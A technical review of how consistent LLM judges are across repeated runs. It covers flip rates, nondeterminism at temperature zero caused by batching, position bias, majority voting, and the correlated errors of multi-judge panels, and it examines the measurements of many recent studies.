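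In work on ranking-based rewards that compared generative and discriminative models, Wang, Zhu and colleagues write that verdicts can be stochastic, "especially when the reward reasoning is involved", and give this as a reason to take majority votes. But they don't report how often verdicts change between runs, with or without reasoning.

The closest measurement in their appendix concerns a different kind of judge, which reasons about a single response and then labels its quality. They recorded the token probability of the positive label:

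| Token probability of the positive label | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 42.3% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 11.7% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 46.0% |

They conclude that the reasoning often determines the label, which fits GPT-4o's narrow spread after reasoning. However, the table doesn't show whether a new trace would change the label, because it would look the same whether the judge gave each response the same label on every run or the label depended entirely on which trace the judge wrote.

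There is better evidence that token probabilities differ between reasoning traces, which is why Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues averaged over 32 of them. This shows that the trace can affect a judge's output, but not that reasoning makes a judge less repeatable.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, suggests the opposite. The main experiment used Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, which can answer with or without an explicit reasoning trace, so the reasoning mode could be changed while the model, prompt and sampling settings stayed the same. Each model answered 1,171 problems in mathematics, science and general knowledge eight times at a temperature of 0.6.

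Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. If a model gives $n$ wrong answers to a problem, and $n_a$ of them are the particular answer $a$, the measure is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

For example, if a model gives five wrong answers, three of them 12 and two of them 15, then $C$ is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1)/(5 × 4), or 0.4. Two wrong answers drawn at random would match 40% of the time.

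Reasoning increased this probability in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks), by a median of 0.133. For the larger model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.297 to 0.487. When the models reasoned, they got fewer problems wrong, and those problems were harder. This could explain part of the increase, so Althoubi looked only at problems on which both modes had produced at least two wrong answers. One comparison had too few such problems, but reasoning still increased the probability in the other nine.

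So repeated samples from a reasoning model can agree because the model keeps making the same mistake. The probability the model assigned to its answer was not a reliable warning of errors either. When the 8-billion-parameter model assigned a higher probability to its answer, the answer was more likely to be correct with reasoning off, but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on.

These results concern answers to problems, not verdicts on pairs of responses, and $C$ would be uninformative for verdicts. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, but a judge that must choose A or B has only one, so any two wrong verdicts on the same pair match and $C$ is always 1. The study makes it plausible that reasoning leads a judge to the same conclusion more often, including the same wrong conclusion, but it doesn't measure whether this happens.

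To study pairwise verdicts, Feng and colleagues took six answers to each of 650 questions and showed judges all 15 pairs per question in both orders. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two verdicts did not favor the same answer. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b became more consistent as its reasoning effort increased from low to medium to high, though the researchers call the improvement minor.

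This is the most relevant evidence of the three, and it counts against the claim that reasoning makes verdicts less stable. But it comes from a single model, and it compares more reasoning with less rather than with none. As in the experiment with fixed criteria, verdicts could have become more consistent because position bias fell, even if chance variation stayed the same or increased. To measure chance variation alone, researchers would need to run the same judge many times on each pair, in the same order, with and without reasoning.

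### Why temperature zero may not give identical output

At a temperature of zero, the same input should produce the same trace and verdict, but it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes this to the way computers add numbers.

A computer stores most numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model performs an enormous number of additions for every token.

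Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same matrix multiplication on a graphics processor 1,000 times, and every result was identical to the last bit. This supports the lab's argument that a common explanation for varying output, many processors working in parallel and finishing in an unpredictable order, is not the main cause.

They found that the main cause is batching. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together, and the number of requests in a batch depends on how busy the server is. The software may divide its additions differently for a small batch than for a large one, which changes the rounding. The numbers behind one user's output therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the server. This affects a judge even if its developer sends exactly the same prompt with the same settings.

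The researchers demonstrated the effect by giving a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and having it write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. Two texts picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

All the texts were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and 8 gave it as "New York City". A rounding difference can change the output only where two tokens are almost equally probable, but a long text has many such places. After the first change, the model is continuing a different text, so further differences become more likely.

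A reasoning judge is more vulnerable to tiny rounding differences than one that writes only a letter. These differences can change a letter-only verdict only if A and B are almost exactly tied. A reasoning judge may write hundreds or thousands of tokens first, and a near-tie between two possible next words at any point can change the reasoning that follows, though the verdict may still be the same. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that verdict variation at temperature zero ranged from 0.13% for one judge to 5–10% for another.

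Thinking Machines Lab solved this problem by rewriting the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The change slowed generation. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds instead of 26. A developer who runs an open-weight judge can make this trade-off, but a customer who uses a judge through a company's online service usually can't. Some services don't offer temperature zero either. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), a study of how models explain their answers, had to use a temperature of 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

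Even if a judge returns the same verdict on every run, that verdict may not be the one it would return most often if it sampled its reasoning. Greedy decoding chooses the most probable token at each step, which doesn't always lead to the most probable verdict. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a judge starts its trace with accuracy 40% of the time, depth 30% and clarity 30%, and that its first word alone determines which topic comes first. If it starts with accuracy, it always chooses B; otherwise, it always chooses A. The probability of A is then 0.60. At a temperature of 0.5, the judge starts with accuracy more often, and the probability of A falls to 0.53. At a temperature of zero, it always starts with accuracy and returns B on every run.

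## How often does a judge contradict itself?

Suppose a judge evaluates one pair ten times and prefers A on eight runs and B on two. The most common verdict is A, and two runs in ten depart from it, so the flip rate is 20%. If the judge may also declare a tie, and returns the three verdicts $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_{\text{tie}}$ times in $N$ runs, the flip rate is

$$f = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A,\, n_B,\, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}.$$

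If the flip rate is 20%, two runs have a 32% chance of contradicting each other. With two possible verdicts, they disagree when exactly one of them departs from the majority, so the earlier formula $2P(A)(1-P(A))$ becomes $2f(1-f)$, where $f$ is the flip rate. The chance of disagreement is almost double the flip rate when flips are rare, and the two are equal at a flip rate of 50%.

Researchers use "flip rate" for two quantities. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Krishna Ayyagari uses it for the chance that two runs disagree, which is the chance that asking again would change the answer. The flip rate $f$ is how often a single run differs from the majority verdict.

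The measured flip rate and the share of pairs on which a judge ever changes its verdict both depend on the number of runs. Flips are counted against the majority verdict from the same runs, so a small sample makes a judge look more consistent than it is. A fair coin has a true flip rate of 50%, but its measured flip rate averages 25% over three tosses, 38% over ten and 44% over fifty. A pair with a true flip rate of 2% has an 18% chance of producing at least one dissenting verdict in ten runs and a 64% chance in fifty.

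### Fifty runs on each pair

*The Coin Flip Judge?*, by Abel Yagubyan, is the study with the most runs per pair. It covers 29 questions in ten categories, including mathematics, coding, writing and ethics. For each question, two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared an answer by GPT-4o-mini with one by GPT-4o. Each model judged each pair 50 times at a temperature of 1 and could answer A, B or tie. The prompt asked for only the label, so changes in a judge's verdict on the same pair come mainly from random sampling of the label rather than from differences in reasoning.

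Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the judges graded them separately. Flip rates would probably be lower on pairs with an obvious winner.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate (95% interval) | 13.3% (7.7–19.4%) | 13.9% (7.7–20.3%) |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |
| Questions above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |

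The overall mean flip rate is 13.6%, but few pairs are near it. In the question-by-question results, GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 11 questions and GPT-4.1-mini never did on 14. (The paper's summary gives 8 and 10, which doesn't match these results.) On four other questions, GPT-4o-mini had flip rates of 44% or 46%, which is what a fair coin would produce in 50 tosses.

Yagubyan writes that roughly one in seven evaluations would change on a second run, but this treats the flip rate as the chance that two runs disagree. For a question with flip rate $f$, that chance is $2f(1-f)$. Its average across questions is at least 18%, or more than one in six. Applying the formula to the overall mean flip rate of 13.6% would give 23.5%, which is too high because many questions have no flips.

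The flip rate on this question could reach 56% because ties count as a third outcome. With only two outcomes, it could not exceed 50%. A tie was the most common verdict, with 44% of the runs, and the other 56% were split between A and B. With three outcomes the flip rate can reach 67%, so it isn't useful to call 56% "worse than a coin toss".

How close a pair is seems to depend on the judge as well as the responses. On five of the 29 questions, one judge never flipped while the other flipped on more than 20% of its runs. On one mathematics question, GPT-4o-mini had a flip rate of 46% and GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of zero. On average, GPT-4o-mini flipped most on coding questions (39%) and GPT-4.1-mini on reasoning problems (32%), but with two to four questions in each category, neither judge's differences between categories were statistically significant.

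The judges also graded each answer on its own 50 times. The average grades of the two answers to a question differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, while repeated grades of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6. In direct comparisons, the judges could declare a tie but still picked winners. Yagubyan considers this a paradox and concludes that forced choices exaggerate tiny differences, but these choices weren't forced. A direct comparison may also pick up a real difference that separate grades miss because both answers get nearly full marks.

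### Chance or position?

The experiment's main weakness is that it randomized the order of the two responses on every run. This is good practice for ranking models, since neither model gains from a judge's position bias. But for measuring repeatability, it mixes flips caused by chance with flips caused by the change in order. A judge that always picks the first response would have a flip rate close to 50%, even though chance plays no part in how it judges.

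Random ordering can only increase disagreement compared with the average for the two fixed orders. Some of the 18% may therefore come from position bias, and the published figures don't show how much.

The same problem affects the test at a temperature of zero, in which Yagubyan ran each pair ten times. The mean flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. He suggests the remaining flips probably come from rounding and batching on OpenAI's servers. But GPT-4.1-mini's flips were confined to seven of the 29 questions, where its flip rate averaged about 33%. A judge whose verdict depended entirely on the order of the responses would average about 38% in ten runs. These judges wrote only a label, so rounding could change a verdict only if two labels were almost equally likely. Position bias could explain many of the flips on the seven questions.

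Yagubyan reports a position bias, based on GPT-4o-mini's most common verdict being A on 21 of the 29 questions. But the paper uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for the answer GPT-4o-mini wrote, which was not always first because the order was random. If A means GPT-4o-mini's answer, the judge may be favoring its own model's writing. If A means the first position, then on ten questions the judge chose the first answer 50 times out of 50, no matter which answer it was, which is hard to believe for simple knowledge questions.

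Ayyagari separated the two causes in a pilot test with 80 prompts. The judges compared answers from two Gemini models ten times in each order, at a temperature of zero. When the order was the same, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed 2.86% of the time for one order and 2.89% for the other. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 6.2% and 7.6%. Position bias can't explain these disagreements, because both runs used the same order.

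### Does the wording of the prompt matter?

For ten of the questions, Yagubyan also tried a second prompt, with 20 runs per prompt for each judge. Switching prompts changed the most common verdict in 5 of 20 cases and changed the flip rate by an average of 13.4 percentage points. He describes the two prompts as equivalent in meaning, but the first asks for exactly one label, while the second asks the judge to think step by step before giving its verdict. The second prompt generally produced more flips, possibly because of the reasoning rather than the wording.

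The test also lacked a control. On a close pair, the majority over 20 runs can change even when the prompt stays the same, so some of the five changes may not have been caused by the prompt change.

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, tested how often a judge changes its decisions when its instructions stay the same. GPT-4.1, at a temperature of zero, compared fixed answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 coding and mathematics prompts. For each prompt, Yorke averaged the judge's verdicts in the two orders and recorded a win, a tie or a loss. Repeating the original instructions changed 21.2% of these outcomes. Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed 26.9%, and repeating those new instructions changed 19.3%. The new instructions therefore changed only 6.7 percentage points more outcomes than a rerun did on average.

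### How many votes reproduce the majority?

If single runs are unreliable, a developer can ask the judge several times and take a majority vote. Yagubyan estimated how many runs are needed by repeatedly drawing small samples from the 50 recorded runs and checking whether each sample's majority matched the majority of all 50.

| Number of votes | Samples that match the 50-run majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86.6% |
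| 3 | about 90% |
| 11 | about 95% |
| 20 | about 97% |

The first votes help most. The second and third together add about 3 percentage points, while the next eight add only about 5.

The number of votes needed varies widely between questions. Yagubyan calls a question easy if its flip rate, averaged over the two judges, is below 10%, and hard otherwise. The 14 easy questions need one vote for 90% agreement and three for 95%. The 15 hard ones need 15 votes for 90% and more than 50 for 95%. The paper's abstract says that 15 votes are enough for 95% agreement on high-variance questions, but the figure of more than 50, from the detailed table, is more plausible, since 11 votes are already needed when the easy questions are included.

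The figure in the table makes sense only if the same run could be drawn more than once. Without replacement, a sample of 50 would contain every run and match the majority every time, so no question could need a larger sample.

A more basic limitation is that the curve measures agreement with the judge's own majority, not with the correct answer. Its first point is the chance that one run matches the majority, which is one minus the mean flip rate and so adds no new information. Yagubyan nevertheless describes the flips as incorrect outcomes and estimates that a 100-question benchmark contains about 14 of them. The study has no human labels, so it can't show whether the majority or the runs that disagreed with it were right.

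### Other judges, other pairs

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight models three times each on 761 comparisons of conversations from MT-Bench. The temperature was 0.6, the judges could declare a tie, and the prompt was the same on every run. The researchers measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

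where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same verdicts were assigned at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The correction matters when one verdict is much more common than the others. If two judges each choose A 95% of the time at random, they will agree on 90.5% of pairs.

Llama 3.1 70B had an alpha of 0.265 across its three runs, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 had 0.507, and Qwen3-32B had 0.563. All three were well below the conventional threshold of 0.8. Different people judging the same conversations had an alpha of 0.478, so Llama's runs agreed with each other less than different people did. It would be fairer to compare the models with one person judging the same pair twice, but Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that existing benchmarks don't collect such data.

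Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on all three runs for 61.3% of the comparisons. If the other 38.7% all split two to one, two randomly chosen runs would disagree on 26% of comparisons, and any three-way splits would raise that figure. Even 26% is higher than the 18% for the two OpenAI judges, although Qwen3-32B ran at a lower temperature and saw the responses in the same order each time. The models, prompts and conversations all differed, so the reason is unclear.

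In Ayyagari's main experiment, which was much larger, four judges compared answers from ten models with those of a fixed reference model. The reference answer always came first, and each judge made every comparison ten times at a temperature of zero. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, two runs of the same comparison disagreed 4.9% of the time on the Arena-Hard benchmark and 5.3% on AlpacaEval 2. About seven in eight comparisons had the same verdict in all ten runs. Among the Arena-Hard comparisons that did change, only 26% had a single dissenting verdict, and half were split seven to three or more evenly.

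Claude Haiku 4.5 was far more consistent in the main experiment, with disagreement of only 0.13% on Arena-Hard, compared with almost 3% in the pilot. The main experiment compared modern models with a March 2023 version of GPT-4, so many comparisons may have had an obvious winner, whereas the pilot compared two related Gemini models. The researchers had also changed how the judge returned its verdict, so the choice of pairs may not explain the whole difference. A flip rate therefore applies only to the pairs and prompt used to measure it.

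Ayyagari didn't prevent the cloud service from reusing stored answers, which would make a judge look more consistent than it is. If the service reused answers more often for some models, that could also explain part of the difference between judges. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning budget the service allowed, and more reasoning might have made it either more consistent or less consistent.

Converting the rates to the chance that two runs disagree puts them on a common scale. All the results below are for pairs, and a change to or from a tie counts as a disagreement.

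| Source and judge | Temperature | Order of responses | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Coin Flip Judge?*: two small OpenAI judges | 1.0 | Random | At least 18% |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier: Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | Fixed | At least 26% |
| *Pinned and Still Unstable*: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | Fixed | 4.9–5.3% |
| *Pinned and Still Unstable*: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | Fixed | 0.1–0.2% |
| *Pinned and Still Unstable*: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | Fixed | 5.2–9.7% |
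| Yorke: GPT-4.1, reasoning first | 0 | Both, averaged | 17.7–21.2% |
| Yorke: GPT-4.1, label only | 0 | Both, averaged | 2.0–7.0% |

GPT-4.1's rate of about 20% is surprisingly high for a temperature of zero, but Yorke had deliberately chosen two models of similar strength, so many comparisons were close. Each outcome also depended on two verdicts, either of which could change. Most changes were to or from a tie. With the default instructions, the judge switched from one winner to the other on only 2.0% of prompts. The 20% rate is therefore less of a concern for a developer who needs a reliable winner than for one who uses the verdicts to decide which pairs are too close to call.

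The outcome changed between runs much more often when the judge had only a weak preference. Yorke used one run to measure the strength of the preference and two others to count changes. When the first run showed an exact tie, the outcome changed between the other two on 43.4% of prompts. When it showed one of the two strongest levels of preference, the outcome changed on about 5%.

In Yorke's results, setups in which GPT-4.1 reasoned first were several times less stable than those in which it wrote only a label. With the default criteria, the label-only version also dropped several other instructions, so the comparison is cleaner with the criteria that put accuracy first. There, the rate was 19.3% with reasoning and 2.0% without. This fits the earlier argument that at a temperature of zero, a long trace gives tiny rounding differences many more chances to change the verdict. It doesn't show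 what would happen at a higher temperature, where a label-only judge would also vary by chance.

This also doesn't show that the label-only judge was better. With the default criteria, that judge produced ties on 43.5% of prompts, compared with 18.5% when it reasoned first. Because the outcome is an average over both orders, a tie can mean that the judge found the answers equal twice, or that it preferred whichever answer came first both times. A judge with a strong position bias could therefore produce the same tie on every run and look perfectly repeatable.

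### Verdicts on single responses and trajectories

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently judges evaluate computer-using agents. The judge reads a record of what an agent did, including screenshots and the agent's own text, and decides whether the agent completed its task. It doesn't compare two responses, so position bias between responses can't occur. Rerunning judges on the same records at a temperature of 0.7 flipped 6–9% of their verdicts, while their overall accuracy stayed about the same. GPT-5.5 was the most consistent of the judges that were rerun.

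They used this figure to interpret their other experiments, much as Yorke did. Changing which screenshots the judge saw flipped 5–7% of verdicts, no more than a rerun would. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions flipped 22.7%, well beyond chance. The 6–9% isn't directly comparable to the rates for pairs, because whether an agent saved a file is often a clearer question than which of two good answers is better.

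Haldar and Hockenmaier also had the judges label single summaries as consistent or inconsistent with a source article. Alpha was higher than for the conversations, ranging from 0.326 for Llama to 0.788 for Qwen3-32B. Asking the models to think step by step or giving them worked examples made almost no difference to their consistency.

The researchers also turned sampling off, so that each model would give the same label every time. They conclude that this harms accuracy, but the effect was small:

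| Judge | Single run, average | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Turning sampling off (greedy decoding) lowered the score by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points compared with an average single run, which is no more than the normal variation between runs. Voting raised it by 1.2 to 2.5 points. The results are therefore better evidence that voting helps on this task than that greedy decoding hurts.

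### Newer models and trained judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the broadest recent study of pairwise judgments. It tested 21 general-purpose models released up to March 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To measure consistency, the researchers had the models judge each pair three to five times in each order, at a temperature of zero and with response caching disabled. They compared consistency with position bias for 16 of the models.

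Two of the 16 judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 but a large position bias. Qwen's share of verdicts favoring the first response was 19 percentage points away from 50%, which the researchers treat as unbiased. A developer who reran these judges with the responses in only one order would have missed the bias. Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.4 points away from 50%, but GPT-5.4 was 8.3 points away, so newer models can still have this bias.

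No published study appears to measure flip rates on pairs for the strongest models of late 2026, or for reasoning judges trained specifically as reward models, such as Think-RM. Mahan and colleagues ran their trained judge 32 times on each pair, but used the runs for majority votes. Sun, Cheng and colleagues provide indirect evidence from their trained judge for computer-using agents. They looked for records that it misjudged with greedy decoding but sometimes judged correctly when they sampled its output. These made up most of the set of about 3,100 records used for further training. So a trained judge can contradict itself, but because these records were deliberately selected, their number doesn't show how often it does.

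Results from general-purpose models may not apply to trained judges. Rewarding only correct verdicts encourages a judge to give the more likely answer every time, which should reduce flips. Training it to write much longer reasoning traces could have the opposite effect. Developers who use GRPO already have data that could help settle this, because the judge evaluates each training pair several times. The share of pairs on which all its verdicts agree would give a first estimate of its repeatability.

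## Which errors disappear when the judge is asked again?

A majority vote removes errors that a judge makes on fewer than half of its runs on a given pair. If the judge picks the wrong response on most runs, voting makes the wrong verdict more likely. The benefit of asking again therefore depends on how the judge's errors are spread across pairs, which its average accuracy doesn't show.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

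Suppose a judge picks the better response with probability $q$ on each run, and the runs are independent. The number of correct verdicts in $n$ runs then follows the binomial distribution. For an odd number of runs, the majority is correct with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, q^k (1-q)^{n-k}.$$

Each term is the probability of exactly $k$ correct verdicts. If $q$ is 0.7, the probability of three correct verdicts in three runs is 0.7³, or 0.343. The probability of exactly two is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.441, so the majority is correct 78.4% of the time.

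| Correct on a single run | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 62% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |

The gain per extra call shrinks quickly. For a judge that is right 70% of the time, each extra call adds about 4 points of accuracy when going from one vote to three, but only about 1.6 when going from five to nine. A second vote alone adds nothing, because if the developer breaks ties at random, the chance of a correct result is $q^2 + q(1-q) = q$, where $q$ is the accuracy of a single vote.

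Repeated runs are independent if the judge samples a new reasoning trace each time. At a temperature of zero, most runs return the same verdict as the first, so voting across them changes little.

A judge with an average accuracy of 70% is unlikely to have the same 70% chance of being right on every pair. Suppose it is right on 90% of runs for 60% of the pairs, and on 40% of runs for the rest. Its average accuracy is 70%. Taking a majority vote over three runs raises this to 72.4%, but with nine runs it is only 70.6%. With more runs it falls toward 60%, the share of pairs on which the judge is usually right. Agreement with the judge's own majority, which Yagubyan measured, would approach 100% even as accuracy fell.

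Haldar and Hockenmaier's results suggest that a real judge's errors are also concentrated on certain items. Taking the majority of three votes raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy at labelling summaries only from 79.4% to 80.6%. If the model had been equally likely to label each summary correctly, the majority would have been right about 89% of the time, so most of its errors must have recurred from run to run.

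### Swapping the order of the responses

Position bias is the best-studied error that recurs when the judge is asked again, and a developer can counter it without knowing which response is better. For example, a judge might prefer the better response on 90% of runs when it comes first but on only 40% when it comes second.

| Order | Share of votes for X | Winner after many votes |
|---|---|---|
| X always first | 90% | X |
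| X always second | 40% | Y |
| Half the votes in each order | 65% | X |

If X always comes second, it wins a nine-vote majority only 27% of the time, and collecting more votes lowers that percentage. If the developer instead collects five votes in each order, X wins 79% of the time, ties 16% and loses less than 6%.

Choosing the order at random for every call also gives X an average of 65% of the votes, but is slightly less reliable. Over ten calls, X wins 75% of the time and loses 9%, because X sometimes happens to come second in most of the calls.

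Balanced voting favors X if X's shares of the vote in the two orders add up to more than 100%. If the judge preferred X in 80% of runs when it came first and 10% when it came second, X would average 45%, and balanced voting would choose Y. Balancing removes the advantage of appearing first or second, but it doesn't correct a preference for the wrong response.

When a judge outputs token probabilities without writing a reasoning trace, one call in each order is enough to find the average across the two orders. Wang, Zhang and Choi also used this average. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, average the two orders this way before ranking any responses. If the judge reasons first, each probability would depend on a sampled trace, so the developer would still need several runs in each order.

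*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests balancing on a related problem, where judges choose a score from a list and may favor certain positions in it. The researchers called the judge ten times per item, either balancing the order of the list across calls or keeping it the same. Balancing gave a detectably higher correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 comparisons and never a lower one. The gains were clearest for the judges with the strongest bias.

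With only one call in each order, a common rule is to accept a verdict if both calls agree and record a tie if they don't, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. This rule doesn't raise average accuracy if a tie earns half a point. Suppose a judge always picks whichever response comes first in a certain pair. It is right in one order and wrong in the other, so the pair contributes (100% + 0%)/2, or exactly 50%, to its average accuracy. That is also what the pair contributes on average if the judge sees it once in a random order. If $c$ is the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders and $i$ the share on which its verdict depends on the order, then

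$$\text{average accuracy} = c + \frac{i}{2}.$$

Average accuracy can't distinguish a consistent judge from one whose verdict sometimes depends on the order of the responses. A judge that is right in both orders on 70% of pairs, wrong in both on 10% and inconsistent on 20% has an average accuracy of 80%, the same as a judge with no position bias that is right on 80% of pairs and wrong on 20%.

The developer can still use the second call to find the less reliable verdicts. In every 100 pairs, the first judge's two verdicts agree on 80, and it is right on 70 of those, or 87.5%. The developer can send the other 20 pairs to a person or a stronger judge. But disagreement between two calls doesn't prove position bias. A judge that is right on 70% of runs in either order has no such bias, yet its verdicts in the two orders would conflict 42% of the time by chance.

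The favored position also varies. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) counts the comparisons, excluding ties, in which swapping the order of the responses affected a judge's choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 of these, and in 794 it chose the second response in both orders. It chose the first response in both orders only once. GPT-4o-mini also mostly favored the second position, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had far fewer such comparisons (142) and a weaker preference. *DIAL* (2026) adds that sensitivity to order depends on the task and the difficulty of the comparison. A developer therefore can't measure the bias once and apply the same correction everywhere.

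Some errors persist even when the judge is asked again and the order of the responses is swapped. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, describe a user who asked for a college recommendation in which the letter p appears at least 15 times. Response A contains 16 and Response B contains 13. A judge called Rubric-ARM compared them three times in each order and chose B every time, once explaining that only B met the requirement. Liu and Wang's own judge, which scores responses separately, counted the letters with a short program and favored A in all six runs.

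### Repeatable but biased

Norman and colleagues found that some judges reliably give the same verdict when asked again but still have a strong position bias. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks: MT-Bench (2,391 pairs with experts' preferences), JudgeBench (350 pairs with objectively correct answers), and RewardBench (2,981 pairs). The consistency tests used only MT-Bench and JudgeBench.

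The table shows results for six of the judges on JudgeBench. The paper calls its measure of repeatability Krippendorff's alpha, but the published numbers fit the share of repeated runs that agree. The first column subtracts that share from one to give the share that disagree.

| Judge | Reruns in the same order disagree | Verdict changes when the order is swapped | Agreement with the correct label |
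|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.1% | 36.7% | 64.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.4% | 38.0% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.5% | 21.9% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7% | 10.5% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.2% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.2% | 2.0% | 96.4% |

Qwen 3 8B is as repeatable as the two best judges here, but swapping the responses changes more than a third of its verdicts. If ties are ignored, the formula for average accuracy implies that it is right in both orders on only about 46% of pairs. Paying for a second call to this judge is almost a waste of money unless the developer swaps the responses, which exposes many verdicts that they shouldn't trust.

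For Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, swapping the order of the two responses changed verdicts no more often than asking again in the same order did. Chance could explain all of their apparent sensitivity to order, in which case balancing the order would correct little. The researchers turned reasoning off or limited it where they could, so the results may differ for judges that reason at length.

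The order of the responses matters more on difficult pairs. Across the 17 judges in the detailed results, swapping the order changed an average of 9.9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17.3% on the harder JudgeBench. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figure rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. A developer who tested that judge only on MT-Bench would have thought it fairly robust. It also ranked fifth of the 21 judges for agreement with human labels on MT-Bench, but twentieth on JudgeBench.

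These swap results are easier to interpret than the paper's headline measure of position bias, which put Qwen 3 8B 19 points from an even split on MT-Bench. Swapping the order of the responses changed 18.9% of its verdicts there. Without ties, that many changes could move the share of verdicts for the first response at most 9.5 points from an even split. MT-Bench allows ties, and the way the researchers counted them may explain the larger headline figure.

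Norman and colleagues also warn that raw agreement with human labels overstates judges' reliability, because some agreement occurs by chance. They prefer Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this much as Krippendorff's alpha does. On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 79–85%, but kappa was only 0.38–0.51. Chance explains only part of this gap, since 85% agreement with three equally likely outcomes would give a kappa of about 0.77. The raw figure excludes pairs that people considered ties, while kappa apparently includes them, so much of the gap probably reflects the judges' difficulty in recognizing ties.

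Some biases were small. The correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two responses was below 0.011 for all 21 judges on MT-Bench, though the study used only one prompt for comparisons.

### More judges instead of more runs

If one judge keeps repeating an error, another judge might not share it. The benefit of a panel depends on how often its members are wrong about the same pairs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures this with a formula from survey statistics. If $k$ judges vote, and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the effective number of independent votes is

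$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

The correlation between judges' errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges make exactly the same errors. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 1,000 RewardBench pairs the correlation was 0.44, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44), or about 2, independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.44, or 2.3, independent judges.

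| Method on RewardBench | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority of nine judges | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 95.5% |
| Nine independent judges with the same error rates (simulated) | 99.5% |

The best judge beat the panel because the weaker judges could outvote it. But a developer needs labelled pairs to know which judge is best, so a panel may still be reasonable when no labels exist. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy left the result at 92.7%. A method that also accounted for the correlations between judges closed about a fifth of the gap to independent voting, but did worse than a simple majority vote on another dataset.

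Kohli tested the same panel on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labeled by 100 people. The first five judges provided 90% of the independence of all nine. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02% for independent judges. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

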